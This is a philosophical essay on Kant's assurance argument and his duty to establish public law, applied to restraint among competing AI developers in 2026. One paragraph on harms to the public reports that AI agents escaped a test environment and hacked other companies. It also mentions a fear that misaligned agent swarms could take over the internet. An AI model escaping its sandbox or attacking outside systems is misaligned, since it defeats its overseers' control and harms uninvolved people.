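# Kant's State of Nature and AI Competition: Missing Assurance and the Duty to Establish Public Law

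## Kant's terms and the competition among AI developers

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and in 2026 the heads of several of them said that development should slow down. Suppose one of these companies concludes that it should pause training, or that its next model needs a safeguard that will take months to build, but it expects its rivals to do neither. What does it owe in that position, and to whom?

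The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) addressed a similar problem in the Doctrine of Right, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He considered property among people who live side by side with no public law over them. He argued that nobody in that condition has to leave another's possessions alone without assurance that the other will do the same, and that everyone has a duty to leave that condition and establish public law. A developer that cites its rivals to explain why it will not hold back alone is relying on something like the first claim, so it must also address the second. No published work appears to apply the full argument to AI developers, so applying it means reconstructing the case from Kant's text, his interpreters and what developers have said about their own position.

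### Right, virtue and coercion

In *The Science of Right* (W. Hastie's title for his English translation), Kant sets three limits on the concept of right. First, it covers only the outward dealings of one person with another. Second, it covers what people choose to do, not what they merely wish for, so kindness and unkindness fall outside it. Third, it disregards the purpose behind a choice. When a trader buys goods to sell again, the form of the transaction matters for right, but whether the trader makes a profit does not. Within these limits, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law (the passage begins at volume 6, page 230 of the standard Academy edition). This test applies only to conduct, so a man who wishes to rob his neighbour but does not act on the wish wrongs nobody.

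A duty of right is a duty to another person that others may enforce, whatever the motive for complying. Duties of virtue concern motives and ends, and nobody may force another to fulfil them. Beneficence is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy* lists several ways in which Kant distinguishes the two kinds of duty, and notes that some scholars doubt whether these amount to one consistent distinction. Enforceability is the important one for the developer's question.

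Kant derives the permission to coerce from the concept of right. Someone who wrongs another person hinders that person's freedom. Force that stops the wrong hinders a hindrance to freedom, so it is consistent with freedom under a universal law. In Kant's example of a debt, a creditor's right to payment means that he may make the debtor pay, not merely that he may bring the debtor to feel an obligation.

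How others may respond when a developer skips a safeguard therefore depends on which kind of duty it falls under. If it is a duty of virtue, they may criticise the company and take their business elsewhere, but if it is a duty of right, they may in principle compel the company to adopt it, however sincere its mission statement is.

### Two neighbours and a field

Kant recognises only one innate right, meaning a right that each person has without doing anything to acquire it. This right is freedom, which he defines at 6:237 as independence from constraint by another's choice, so far as that independence is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. It includes bodily security and a kind of equality, which means that nobody has to accept an obligation from others that he could not place on them in return. The argument about assurance draws on this equality. All other rights are acquired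 through an act and concern something external, such as a piece of land or another person's performance of a contract.

In section 7, Kant used a field to explain how something can belong to a person who is somewhere else. Suppose two farmers, Anna and Bruno, have a strip of ground between their farms, and Anna ploughs it and declares it hers. If Bruno drags her off while she is standing on it, he violates her innate right whether or not she owns the soil. If he sows the strip overnight while she is at home, he touches nobody, so he wrongs her only if the field is still hers when she is away from it. A right of that sort also takes something from Bruno that her innate right did not, because he was free to use the ground until she claimed it.

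Anna's declaration alone cannot bind Bruno. Suppose she sincerely believes the boundary follows the hedge, while he sincerely believes it follows an old ditch, which would put the strip on his side. If either farmer's word settled the matter, that farmer would be making law for the other by choice alone. Kant rules this out in section 8 of the Doctrine of Right, because a single will cannot serve as a compulsory law for everybody. In section 14 he extends the point to "a dual or other particular will", so a bargain between Anna and Bruno would impose nothing on a third farmer who grazes sheep on the strip.

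Only what Kant calls an omnilateral will, the united will of everyone under the law, can bind them all. He does not mean an actual vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his related idea of an original contract as a test of whether a whole people could possibly consent to a law, regardless of how its members would vote.

So some public body has to make the law for the field, judge disputes under it and enforce the result in everyone's name. A lawful condition (Kant's "civil" condition) is one in which public law, courts and enforcement bind everyone alike. The state of nature is any condition without them, however peaceful. Kant says in section 41 that it can contain marriages, households and other forms of society, so Anna and Bruno may dine together every Sunday and still be in a state of nature. Anna's claim to the strip has some force there, but it stays provisional until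 public law confirms it.

Kant's state of nature is less violent than that of Thomas Hobbes, who described it in *Leviathan* (1651) as a war of all against all and gave each person's own safety as the reason to leave it. Kant mentions people's inclination to lord it over one another in section 42, but his argument in section 44 does not depend on it. However well-disposed people may be, he writes there, each still does what seems good and right in his own eyes, and when they disagree about a right they have no competent judge to give a ruling. The defect is the absence of public authority, which would remain even if everyone meant well. If this is correct, the argument can apply to AI even if no developer is reckless or greedy. Two careful companies that disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe enough to release would already be in the position of Anna and Bruno, provided that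 no public authority can decide between them.

### The competition in December 2026

Most of the leading developers are American. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026), the former US Treasury official Connor Martin counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the top four. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to the statement, which the blogger Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, "each company—and country" is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei (2026)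 went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He committed Anthropic to one unilateral step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Under his plan, common limits on the rate of progress had to wait for coordination among companies and then among governments.

A firm that adopts a safeguard can lose its position because testing uses time and staff that could have gone into the next model, while customers and investors can turn to a competitor that did not wait. The pressure on prices suggests that firms have little slack. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reported in August that OpenAI would cut the price of one model by 80% and of another by 20%, and that Anthropic had abandoned a planned price rise, as Chinese firms narrowed the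 gap. Both American companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay his company's offering.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks defeat. Martin makes the same comparison in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. As he reads them, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down "without some assurance" that the other will not take advantage, which is close to Kant's own condition. Competition does not always rule out restraint, at least by Anthropic's own account. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the company has at many points given up revenue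 or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If the firms agreed to restrain themselves together, they would share such losses, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter them from cooperating even where cooperation would plainly make AI safer.

The rivalry between the United States and China puts governments under similar pressure. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruling out a moratorium because the country would lose its competitive edge over China. The article appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, and the Chinese experts it cites interpret American calls to slow down and refusals to do so as two versions of one effort to contain China.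 Amodei rejects a pause, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the rivalry. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he favours pausing early and then trying hard to reach an international deal.

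As of early December, the labs were still discussing limits that each would adopt for itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's loss curve and pointed out drawbacks of basing limits on loss.

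### Rivals, the public and states

A developer might owe restraint to its rivals, the other companies in the race at home and abroad. In the field example, if Anna and Bruno owe each other anything, they must leave each other's possessions alone. But a share of the market is hard to count as a possession when a trader's profit is irrelevant to right, and a developer that releases a model early takes nothing out of a competitor's hands. The two situations are similar in structure because a limit would serve all the parties if all of them kept to it, but would put anyone who kept to it alone at a disadvantage.

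The public is in a different position, since most people do not compete with AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. People harmed by such an event could have a complaint against a developer without having acquired anything from it or made any agreement with it. If they have a claim of right to the developer's restraint, it would rest at least partly on innate right.

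A developer's own government makes and enforces the law under which the company operates, so the company may owe it obedience, and perhaps help in writing better rules. But states also face one another, and in section 44 of the Doctrine of Right, Kant writes that individuals, nations and states can never be safe from each other's violence before a lawful condition exists. An American developer and a Chinese one each have a government above them, but no legislature or court above both governments can enforce a common rule about AI.

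Kant's two claims suggest three answers to the developer's question. The first is that a developer without assurance does not owe its rivals unilateral restraint, and its duty is instead to build enforceable rules for all developers. The second is that it still owes restraint to people outside the race, whatever its rivals do. The third is that developers already live under public law, so Kant's permission for the state of nature never applied to them.

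## Why Kant makes forbearance depend on assurance

Kant argues that forbearance depends on assurance in section 8 of the Doctrine of Right (6:255–256), in a dense paragraph about property. He restates the claim in section 42 (6:307), where he turns from private dealings to public law. Forbearance means leaving alone something one could take or use to one's own advantage. Assurance means a guarantee, independent of others' goodwill, that they will observe the same limits.

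In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein (2009) points out that Kant's duties of right depend on what other people do, because they always concern what one person may enforce against another. They cannot require Anna to act as she would in an ideal world when she does not live in one. This may surprise readers who know Kant for unconditional duties.

### The argument of section 8

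With Anna's strip of ground as the example, the argument has six steps.

1. When Anna declares the strip hers, she declares that everyone else must keep off it. Nobody had that obligation before.
2. In making the claim she concedes that she must likewise keep off what belongs to others, because an obligation of this kind comes from a universal rule.
3. She therefore has no obligation to leave alone what Bruno declares to be his unless everyone else assures her that they will treat her possessions on the same principle.
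4. One person's will cannot provide this assurance, because it cannot serve as a compulsory law for everybody. If it did, it would violate the freedom that each person has under universal laws.
5. Only a will that binds everyone, and so a collective will with power behind it, can give each person the assurance.
6. People live under such a will only in a lawful condition. Kant concludes that only there can anything external belong to anyone, though he qualifies this in section 9.

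Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Theft is common, and nobody thinks this allows everyone else to steal, so it is not obvious why Bruno's unreliability should release Anna. But people who live under public law already have assurance in Kant's sense, because a court will order a thief to give back what he took. Anna has no such court. If she had to stay out of Bruno's orchard while he remained free to sow her strip, she would owe him something he did not owe her, which would conflict with the equality in her innate right. Kant adds that people need no special agreement to create this mutual guarantee, because the concept of an external obligation of right already contains it. Without assurance, then, Anna does not owe Bruno forbearance as a matter of right in the first place.

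A promise from Bruno would not give Anna assurance, because her right to have him keep it would itself be an acquired right, with the same defect as her right to the strip. Ripstein applies this argument to agreements for mutual protection and even to non-aggression agreements. A party to such an agreement has assurance only if it can claim a remedy when the other side breaks it, and nobody can enforce a remedy without public law.

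### "Everyone is presumed bad"

In section 42 Kant adds that Anna does not have to wait until Bruno has robbed her to learn prudence, because she can find in herself the human inclination to dominate others and disregard their rights when she feels stronger or more cunning. He ends with a Latin maxim, which Ripstein translates as "Everyone is presumed bad until he has provided security to the contrary". (Ripstein says that Mary Gregor's translation of the Doctrine of Right, which reads quite differently, gets this line wrong.) Under this maxim, Bruno has to provide security if he wants Anna to owe him forbearance, and she does not have to prove that he is hostile.

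Scholars disagree about whether this relies on a low opinion of human beings. Kant did once rely on something like it, in his 1784 lectures on natural law, where he said that a civil condition would be unnecessary if all people had the same insight into right and the same good will. Ripstein does not regard this as Kant's considered view, because Kant claims the opposite in the Doctrine of Right, that people would need public law however good they were. Other interpreters connect the maxim with the "radical evil" in Kant's book on religion. Ripstein's view fits the text better on the main point, since none of the six steps in section 8 refers to anyone's character. The inclination to dominate explains why Anna may demand security before she has suffered a loss, but not why she lacks an obligation in the first place.

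### Why Ripstein calls the problem moral

Ripstein isolates the assurance problem by supposing that all the other problems are solved. Everyone agrees that the strip is Anna's and the orchard is Bruno's, and only public enforcement is missing. Two duties that Kant takes from the Roman jurist Ulpian then conflict. Anna must not wrong others, which seems to mean staying out of the orchard. She must also uphold what Kant calls rightful honour, which means not making herself a mere means for others. If she stays out of the orchard without assurance that Bruno will stay off her strip, what she can do with her own land depends on what he happens to want. She limits her choices to suit his, whereas an obligation of right should limit both of them under one law. Bruno would be in the same position if he held back first.

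How often this leads to a fight depends on the people involved. Ripstein imagines a man with weapons and trained guard dogs whose neighbour has neither. The man can take his neighbour's goods, and the neighbour may be wise to let him, but that does not make the arrangement rightful. Kinder neighbours would not solve the problem either, because although a sympathetic person might forgive every trespass, nobody has a duty to be that sympathetic or to assume that others are. Ripstein accepts that tit for tat, in which a person begins by cooperating and retaliates only after the other side cheats, may be prudent, but he denies that what a person may rightfully do depends on what her neighbour happens to choose.

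One might doubt that Anna becomes Bruno's instrument by leaving his apples on the tree, since she might do so simply because she believes they are his, whatever he wants. Ripstein allows for this, because people may serve one another's purposes and choose whom to cooperate with. He denies only that Anna owes it to Bruno and that Bruno could rightfully force her. Elsewhere in the chapter he makes the stronger claim that a person has a duty of right not to let others treat her as a mere means, which might suggest that Anna does wrong by holding back. But a footnote suggests that he has in mind somebody who adopts every other person's purpose on demand. The conclusion of section 8 needs only the weaker claim, since it releases Anna from an obligation without forbidding her to be generous.

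On this account, public enforcement provides assurance mainly through remedies. If Bruno harvests Anna's barley, her right to it survives the theft, and a court that makes him return the grain or pay for it gives her back what was already hers. The prospect of such an order also removes most of the reason to steal, but Ripstein treats that incentive as secondary. In one of his examples, a miner gets lost underground and follows a coal seam beneath someone else's land. No threat could have deterred him, because he did not know he was trespassing, yet the landowner still has a remedy. People can therefore have assurance even though some of them will break the rules, because what they need is confidence that a violation will not deprive them of what is theirs.

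A court and a neighbour with guard dogs both use threats, so Ripstein has to explain why yielding to the court is consistent with rightful honour and yielding to the neighbour is not. He answers that a public authority makes its threat in everyone's name. Anna serves the owner's purposes when she gives way to the dogs, but she serves no private person's purposes when she obeys a law that binds Bruno in the same way.

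### Hobbes and the person who performs first

Hobbes and Kant both thought that agreements are insecure without a common power, but for different reasons. Suppose Anna agrees to help with Bruno's harvest this week, and he agrees to help with hers the next. Anna has to perform first, and by the time her harvest comes, Bruno will already have what he wanted. Ripstein describes the Hobbesian problem as strategic. Nobody wants to be "played for a sucker", so without assurance nobody performs, and contracts become impossible in practice. Kant's problem, as Ripstein reads him, is that nobody can rightfully compel another person to serve his purposes one-sidedly.

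Solving the Hobbesian problem does not solve Kant's. Suppose Bruno has turned up for every harvest in thirty years and Anna is certain that he will come again. She then has no strategic reason to stay at home, and the Hobbesian problem disappears. Kant's problem remains, because her barley still depends on Bruno's character not changing, and neither of them may force the other to keep the agreement. Or suppose Anna buys a guard dog. Bruno might then keep his word out of fear, which would be enough for Hobbes's purposes, but in Kant's terms one private will would merely have gained power over another. Anything that changes what people expect of each other, including reputation, repeated dealings and the threat of retaliation, can ease the strategic problem, but none of these can meet Kant's condition without public authority.

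Tan (2025), in *What is Provisional Possession?*, distinguishes Kant from Hobbes in a similar way. He argues that by security Kant means the security of legal relations between people, not protection from sudden death. This security requires force to ensure that people fulfil their obligations, and legitimacy because only a general will may impose those obligations. Bader, in *Kant and the Problem of Assurance*, stays closer to Hobbes's vocabulary. He describes the state of nature as a state of war in which people lack assurance that others will respect their rights, and he bases the duty to set up a civil condition on that lack. But he, too, sets out to explain what is wrong with a state of war from the point of view of right, so his account does not reduce Kant's argument to prudence.

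### Three defects and three branches of government

Ripstein finds two defects in the state of nature besides the lack of assurance, and he matches each of the three to a branch of government.

| Defect | What it leaves open between Anna and Bruno | Branch that remedies it |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided acquisition | How Anna's act can put Bruno under a new obligation | Legislature |
| Lack of assurance | Whether either of them may enforce a claim | Executive |
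| Indeterminate rights | Where the boundary of the strip runs | Judiciary |

When Anna claims unowned land, Bruno must keep off ground that he was free to use the day before. If she instead buys a rare stamp that he was saving up for, she disappoints him but puts him under no new obligation, because he already had to leave the stamp alone while its previous owner had it. Ripstein argues that Anna can impose the new obligation about land only by using a power that everyone, including Bruno, has conferred on her through a public law about how people acquire land. She can still claim land on her own initiative, without asking Bruno's permission each time.

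The dispute over whether the hedge or the ditch marks the boundary is an example of indeterminate rights. Ripstein argues that no general rule settles all its own applications, since a rule for applying it would need a further rule. Better maps might therefore prevent some of these disputes, but not all. Two people acting in perfect good faith can read the same rule differently, and neither has to accept the other's reading. A court ends the dispute because it has public authority to decide for everyone, and its ruling is final even though the judges may be mistaken.

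Each defect would remain if the other two were cured. If the district had good laws and a wise judge but nobody to enforce the rulings, Anna would be obeying verdicts without assurance that Bruno would obey the next one, so she would again be letting him treat her as a means. If it had a constable and a judge but no legislature, the officials would be imposing their own choices on the farmers. If it had a legislature and a constable but no court, the disputes over the hedge and the ditch would remain unsettled. Ripstein gives the legislature some priority, because enforcement and judgment count as public acts only when they follow a law. In section 45, Kant compares the three powers to a piece of practical reasoning. The legislature lays down a general law, the ruler supplies the command to follow it, and the judge draws the conclusion for the particular case.

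### What Anna has before there is public law

For Kant, Anna's strip can be more hers than anyone else's even if nobody owes her forbearance. In section 9 (6:256–257) he says that people can have external things as their own in the state of nature, but only provisionally. A provisional right is a holding in expectation of public law and in preparation for it. The holding becomes conclusive once public law confirms it.

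Kant has two reasons for wanting this category. First, a civil constitution only secures what people already have, so there must be something for it to secure. Second, he argues in section 44 that if people had nothing of their own before public law, even provisionally, they would have no duties of right about external things, and so no obligation to leave the state of nature and establish public law.

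How much a provisional claim counts for depends on who challenges it. If Anna is willing to submit her claim to a strip of land to a common law and a common judge, while Bruno wants to sow the strip and refuses any judge, Kant says that Anna may rightfully resist him. Her will has no more authority than Bruno's. But on Kant's account, even if everybody else in the district joined Bruno in ordering her off, theirs would still be a one-sided will, with as little legal power to deny her the strip as she has to assert her claim. She may resist because her possession, unlike their demand, is compatible with setting up a lawful condition. Section 9 does not cover the case in which both neighbours are ready for public law, but presumably they should then find a common judge.

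This better standing may be compatible with section 42, though the two seem hard to reconcile. Kant says there that people in the state of nature do each other no wrong even when they make war on one another, but only while they intend to stay in their lawless freedom. That covers two neighbours who both refuse public law, but it does not obviously cover Anna, who would leave the state of nature tomorrow if Bruno would come with her. Whether Bruno wrongs her by taking the strip, or she is merely justified in resisting him when he tries, depends on what a provisional right is.

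### Weak, strong and anticipatory readings

In *The provisionality of property rights in Kant's Doctrine of Right*, Rafeeq Hasan (2018) distinguishes two existing answers and adds his own. On the weak reading, people in the state of nature can already make rightful claims to property and lack only the institutions to secure them. On the strong reading, making such a claim wrongs others. Hasan argues for an anticipatory reading, in which Anna wrongs no one by claiming the strip, but her claim anticipates a condition where nobody has the authority to settle such matters alone.

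*Kant's Hylomorphic Formulation of Right and the Necessity of the State* (2022) describes the two older camps in more detail. It lists Paul Guyer, Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka among the defenders of the weak view, which resembles John Locke's theory that people own property before there is any government. On that view the state's work is largely administrative, such as the surveying of boundaries and recording of deeds that Guyer mentions. Katrin Flikschuh and Alan Brudner hold the strong view, and Flikschuh describes acquisition before the state as "strictly speaking prohibited". The paper also puts Ripstein in the strong camp. He leaves Anna little in the state of nature. She may use force to keep others off the land while she physically possesses it, because they could then dispossess her only by interfering with her person. If she uses force to secure it at any other time, she commits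 aggression that Bruno may resist.

The readings differ on how much forbearance Bruno owes Anna. If the weak reading is correct, he already owes her some respect for the strip, and public law makes that duty precise and enforceable. Even then, as Hasan defines the view, she may use force to protect her property only by making Bruno join a state with her. If the strong reading is correct, Bruno owes her no forbearance about land that she is not occupying, and her fence is an imposition on him. The anticipatory reading falls in between, since Anna may plough and fence the strip without wronging Bruno but cannot decide alone what he owes her in return. He would owe her settled forbearance only once they had a common authority.

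The weak reading fits badly with section 8, where Kant says that there is no obligation without assurance. The strong reading has trouble with section 9, because if Anna's claim wrongs Bruno, it is hard to see why Kant lets her resist him. Hasan's position fits both sections better, though it makes provisional right hard to describe in positive terms. Martin Stone and Hasan later went further in *What Is Provisional Right?* (2022), arguing that provisional right is not a special kind of right, and that Kant uses the term to mark what is imperfect about an act that lacks public authorisation. Tan replies that this merely repeats that nobody can have full property in the state of nature. He thinks first possession has some normative weight of its own, which gives the possessor a preliminary title she can build on.

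Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, argue that provisional ownership is logically impossible, so property cannot generate a duty to submit to a state. Provisional ownership does raise a real difficulty, because Kant defines a right partly by the permission to coerce, and a right that its holder may not enforce looks like a contradiction. Section 9 suggests an answer, since it permits Anna to coerce people who refuse to enter a lawful condition with her. The weak and strong camps disagree about whether that is enough to make her holding a right. But an objection to provisional ownership does not undermine the third step of section 8, because if Anna and Bruno cannot own anything even provisionally, they have still less reason to owe each other forbearance.

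### Two limits on the argument

Kant's release from forbearance covers only acquired rights. Anna did not acquire the right to her own body, and she can never be elsewhere while Bruno uses it, so Ripstein concludes that the problem of assurance cannot arise for this right. Her right to defend herself is purely protective and takes nothing from Bruno, so he owes it to her to keep his hands off even if she has offered him no security. The same protection extends to anything she is physically holding, such as a bag of seed.

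The argument cancels only duties of right. Ripstein notes that Kant leaves room for reasons of virtue to respect claims that nobody could enforce. If Bruno is ill and his family lives on the apples, Anna may have a strong moral reason to leave the orchard alone, even if she has no assurance about her strip.

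## Kant's duty to leave the state of nature

Kant begins section 42 of the Doctrine of Right by commanding people who cannot avoid living side by side to leave the state of nature and enter a lawful condition together. He calls this command the postulate of public right. To explain why it holds, he then says that nobody has to show restraint toward others without assurance that they will do the same.

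Kant describes the condition that people must enter as one of "distributive justice", by which he means that a court decides, under public law, what belongs to whom in each particular case, not that wealth is shared out. In section 41, he writes that everyone who may come into relations of right with others, even involuntarily, has a duty to enter this lawful condition, whereas nobody has a duty to marry or form a household. Kant adds that people in the lawful condition have no duties to each other that they could not already conceive of in the state of nature. Public law changes the form of those duties by making them common and enforceable.

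### From possible rights to public law

The derivation starts from the claim that people must be able to have rights to external things. Suppose that nobody could ever own the strip of ground between Anna's farm and Bruno's. Anna could hold a handful of its soil, but she could never count on a crop. Yet her use of the strip could be compatible with everyone else's freedom under a common law, so ruling out ownership would restrict her freedom to use things without protecting anyone else's. Pinheiro Walla (2025), in *Bridging the Juridical Gap*, calls this an indirect proof, because Kant assumes the opposite of what he wants to show and finds that practical reason would then contradict itself. She adds that one can imagine a world where nobody owns anything, but that a being who acts by choosing and using things cannot consistently will it.

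Kant next draws on his conclusion in section 8 that such rights cannot be conclusive without public law. If Anna and Bruno lived on an endless plain, they might never need public law. But the earth's surface is limited, as Kant points out in section 43, and people affect one another whether they want to or not. Those who cannot avoid each other must therefore create the public law that makes their rights conclusive. Because this is a duty of right, Kant also permits anyone to force others to enter a lawful condition with him.

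A farmer might reply that he would rather do without property than submit to a judge. Kant answers in section 44 that the first thing people must resolve to do is leave the state of nature, unless they want to renounce right altogether. This explains what the farmer would give up by refusing, but it doesn't show that he is forbidden to refuse. That has to come from the first step of the derivation, which rules out choosing a condition in which nobody can own anything, because the farmer would be choosing that condition for his neighbours as well as for himself.

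Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, think Kant deliberately replaced his earlier term, a "principle" of public right, with "postulate". In his *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), a practical postulate is a claim that theory cannot prove but that people must accept because an unconditional moral law depends on it. His examples include free will and the existence of God. Capps and Rivers put public right at the end of a chain of such claims that starts with free will and continues with the existence of other free agents, their innate rights, and the possibility of owning things. They conclude that the postulate requires people both to enter a lawful condition and to understand existing law, however defective, as an imperfect attempt at one.

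### Ulpian's three precepts

Ulpian summed up the law in three precepts: live honourably, wrong no one, and give each his own. Kant rewrites them in the introduction to the Doctrine of Right (6:236–237) as a classification of duties of right. The first becomes the duty of rightful honour. The second is to wrong no one, even if that requires giving up all dealings with other people. He says the third is absurd if taken literally, because nobody can give a person what he already has. He reinterprets it to mean that people who cannot avoid dealing with others must enter a society in which what belongs to each person is secure against everyone else. This restates the postulate of public right.

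Student notes from Kant's lectures show how he arrived at this version. According to Capps and Rivers, one set probably reflects his teaching between 1775 and 1784. In that set, the second precept forbids infringing people's rights, and the third forbids withholding what they are owed. But Kant came to think that breaking a contract violates a person's right just as much as hitting him does, so the second precept already covers both. In notes from about 1784, the third precept has become a command to enter a condition in which everyone's right can be determined. Kant told his students that year that nobody had yet properly seen that entering civil society is one of the first duties. He credited Hobbes with recognising that people must leave the state of nature, but Hobbes had argued from self-preservation, while Kant wanted to show that people owe it to one another to leave.

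The second precept allows a person to withdraw from others. Anna could sell her farm and move to an empty valley, where she would wrong nobody and need no court. Capps and Rivers give this option little weight. As they read Kant, merely being near another person without a common will harms him, so they treat the second precept as a "push factor" out of the state of nature and the third as a "pull factor" into the lawful condition. Kant supports them in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he says that a neighbour in the state of nature injures me by the lawlessness of his condition even if he does nothing to me. But that applies only to neighbours, so someone who has really gone away has satisfied the second precept, and the third does not apply to her.

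Complete withdrawal is rarely possible, and Kant does not discuss partial withdrawal. If Anna gave up the strip for good but kept the rest of her farm, she would presumably no longer need a judge for the strip, though she would still need one for everything else that affected Bruno. If this is right, a person who says she cannot avoid a contest has to show that she cannot leave it, not just that she would lose a lot by leaving.

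### Formal and material wrong

Suppose Bruno takes Anna's barley, Anna takes the fruit from Bruno's orchard, and both intend to go on like this. Kant holds that neither wrongs the other, because each allows the other the same conduct, as if they had agreed to it. But he says both do wrong "in the highest degree" by choosing to remain in a condition where nobody's possessions are secure from violence.

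He explains the difference in a note to section 42, with an example from war. A besieged garrison surrenders on agreed terms, and the enemy mistreats the soldiers as they march out. If the same thing later happens to the enemy's men, the enemy cannot complain. In Kant's terms there is no material wrong, meaning a wrong to a particular party. But both sides have committed a formal wrong, because such conduct takes all validity away from the concept of right and hands everything over to violence.

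Formal wrong depends on what people intend, not on how much damage they do. Two neighbours who never take anything from each other still commit it if both are determined never to accept a common judge. Anna is not guilty of it merely because her district has no court, but she would be if she meant to keep it that way.

It is less clear who suffers the formal wrong. Kant's note mentions the rights of people generally, which suggests that the wrong has no particular victim. But Capps and Rivers call the duty to enter a lawful condition a perfect duty that people owe to each other and may force each other to perform, so someone ought to be able to complain when another person refuses. The two views are consistent if only those who refuse lose the right to complain. Bruno cannot object that Anna rejects every judge when he does the same, but a third farmer who has spent years asking them both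 to accept a judge could object to both. Kant does not discuss such a person, but the rule that combatants do each other no wrong does not cover the third farmer, because he does not intend to stay in lawless freedom.

### A duty that nobody can fulfil alone

Anna can leave Bruno's apples alone without his help, but she needs his help to create a lawful condition. If she wrote a law for the district and appointed a judge herself, she would only be imposing her will on the others. She is permitted to force them to join her, but she may be too weak to do so. If people can only have duties they are able to fulfill, Anna's duty to create a lawful condition seems to disappear as soon as the others refuse.

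One response is that creating a lawful condition is an ongoing task rather than a single act that succeeds or fails. J. P. Messina, in *Kant's Provisionality Thesis* (2019), argues against the standard view that rights are provisional only in the state of nature and during the transition out of it. He thinks Kant's mature position implies that, for beings like us in a world like ours, all acquired rights are necessarily provisional, including rights to territory and sovereignty. If he is right, no founding act completes the task, even for people who already live under a state. That makes the duty less daunting for Anna, since she does not have to produce a finished legal order. But Kant wanted people to leave the state of nature so that their rights would become conclusive, so anyone who accepts Messina's thesis has to say that rights can become more secure and more determinate without ever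 becoming fully conclusive. Messina considers the practical implications of his thesis more modest than others have supposed.

Heather Roff instead changes the duty itself. In *Kantian Provisional Duties*, which Pinheiro Walla quotes at length, she argues that duties of justice in the state of nature have enabling conditions. People who can act must do so, with no discretion, but they may have no duty while civil war or the breakdown of order after a natural disaster prevents them from acting. Roff counts among these provisional duties the founding of civil society, a ruler's duty to govern by republican principles, and the reforms that *Toward Perpetual Peace* allows sovereigns to delay. She insists that her claim is more than the familiar point that nobody has to do the impossible.

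Pinheiro Walla replies that Kant calls only acquired rights provisional, and that his reason for doing so does not apply to duties. People must leave the state of nature because their acquired rights are still unsettled, and she thinks that calling the duty provisional too obscures that reason or makes it circular. She also does not accept that a duty lapses when someone cannot act on it. A person's circumstances may rule out a particular action, but the obligation lies in the principle, and they can fulfil it in another way or later. Kant does allow rulers to postpone some of the reforms in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, but they must not lose sight of the goal or put it off forever.

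The two views often require the same thing. Neither expects Anna to found a court while an army is burning the valley. They differ when she faces an obstacle but can still act, for example when Bruno has refused a judge this year. Anna might conclude from Roff's view that the enabling conditions are missing and that she has no duty for now. Pinheiro Walla's view implies that she has lost only one way of fulfilling the duty and must look for another. This second view fits section 42 better, because Kant's only condition on the postulate is that people cannot avoid one another. He does not require the others to be willing already. The second view also gives the right answer about mutual refusal. If another person's unwillingness could suspend the duty, Anna and Bruno could each excuse the other indefinitely, and Kant's charge of formal wrong would never apply to anyone. Roff's account is more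 persuasive for people who can do nothing at all, though even they may still have the duty and be excused for not fulfilling it.

Pinheiro Walla adds two ethical reasons to leave the state of nature, both about the problems of relying on goodwill. The first is that treating rights as matters of charity can humiliate the people who hold them and flatter the people who help. Suppose Bruno breaks a contract, the third farmer is left without grain for the winter, and Anna feeds him. He has food, but nobody has corrected the wrong, and he now has to be grateful for something he was owed. The second reason is that the burden of helping falls on the few who take that duty seriously. If most farmers ignore the hungry, the conscientious ones must give more, perhaps at the expense of their own happiness, so the people who most deserve to be happy may be the least likely to be. Public institutions would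 relieve them by making everyone contribute. Both reasons support Kant's conclusion, but because they are ethical, they could not by themselves justify forcing anyone to leave the state of nature.

### The sceptics' case

Slenzok and Trzcionka deny that Kant has established any duty to leave the state of nature. They use a test from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, under which a person has a right in the strict sense only if somebody else has a corresponding duty. Where nobody has such a duty, the person has at most a liberty. Both teams in a football match are free to score, for example, but neither has to let the other score. By this test Anna has no right to the strip, even provisionally, because Kant says nobody has to keep off it. If provisional ownership is not a right, there seems to be no duty to leave the state of nature either, because in section 44 Kant makes that duty depend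 on provisional ownership.

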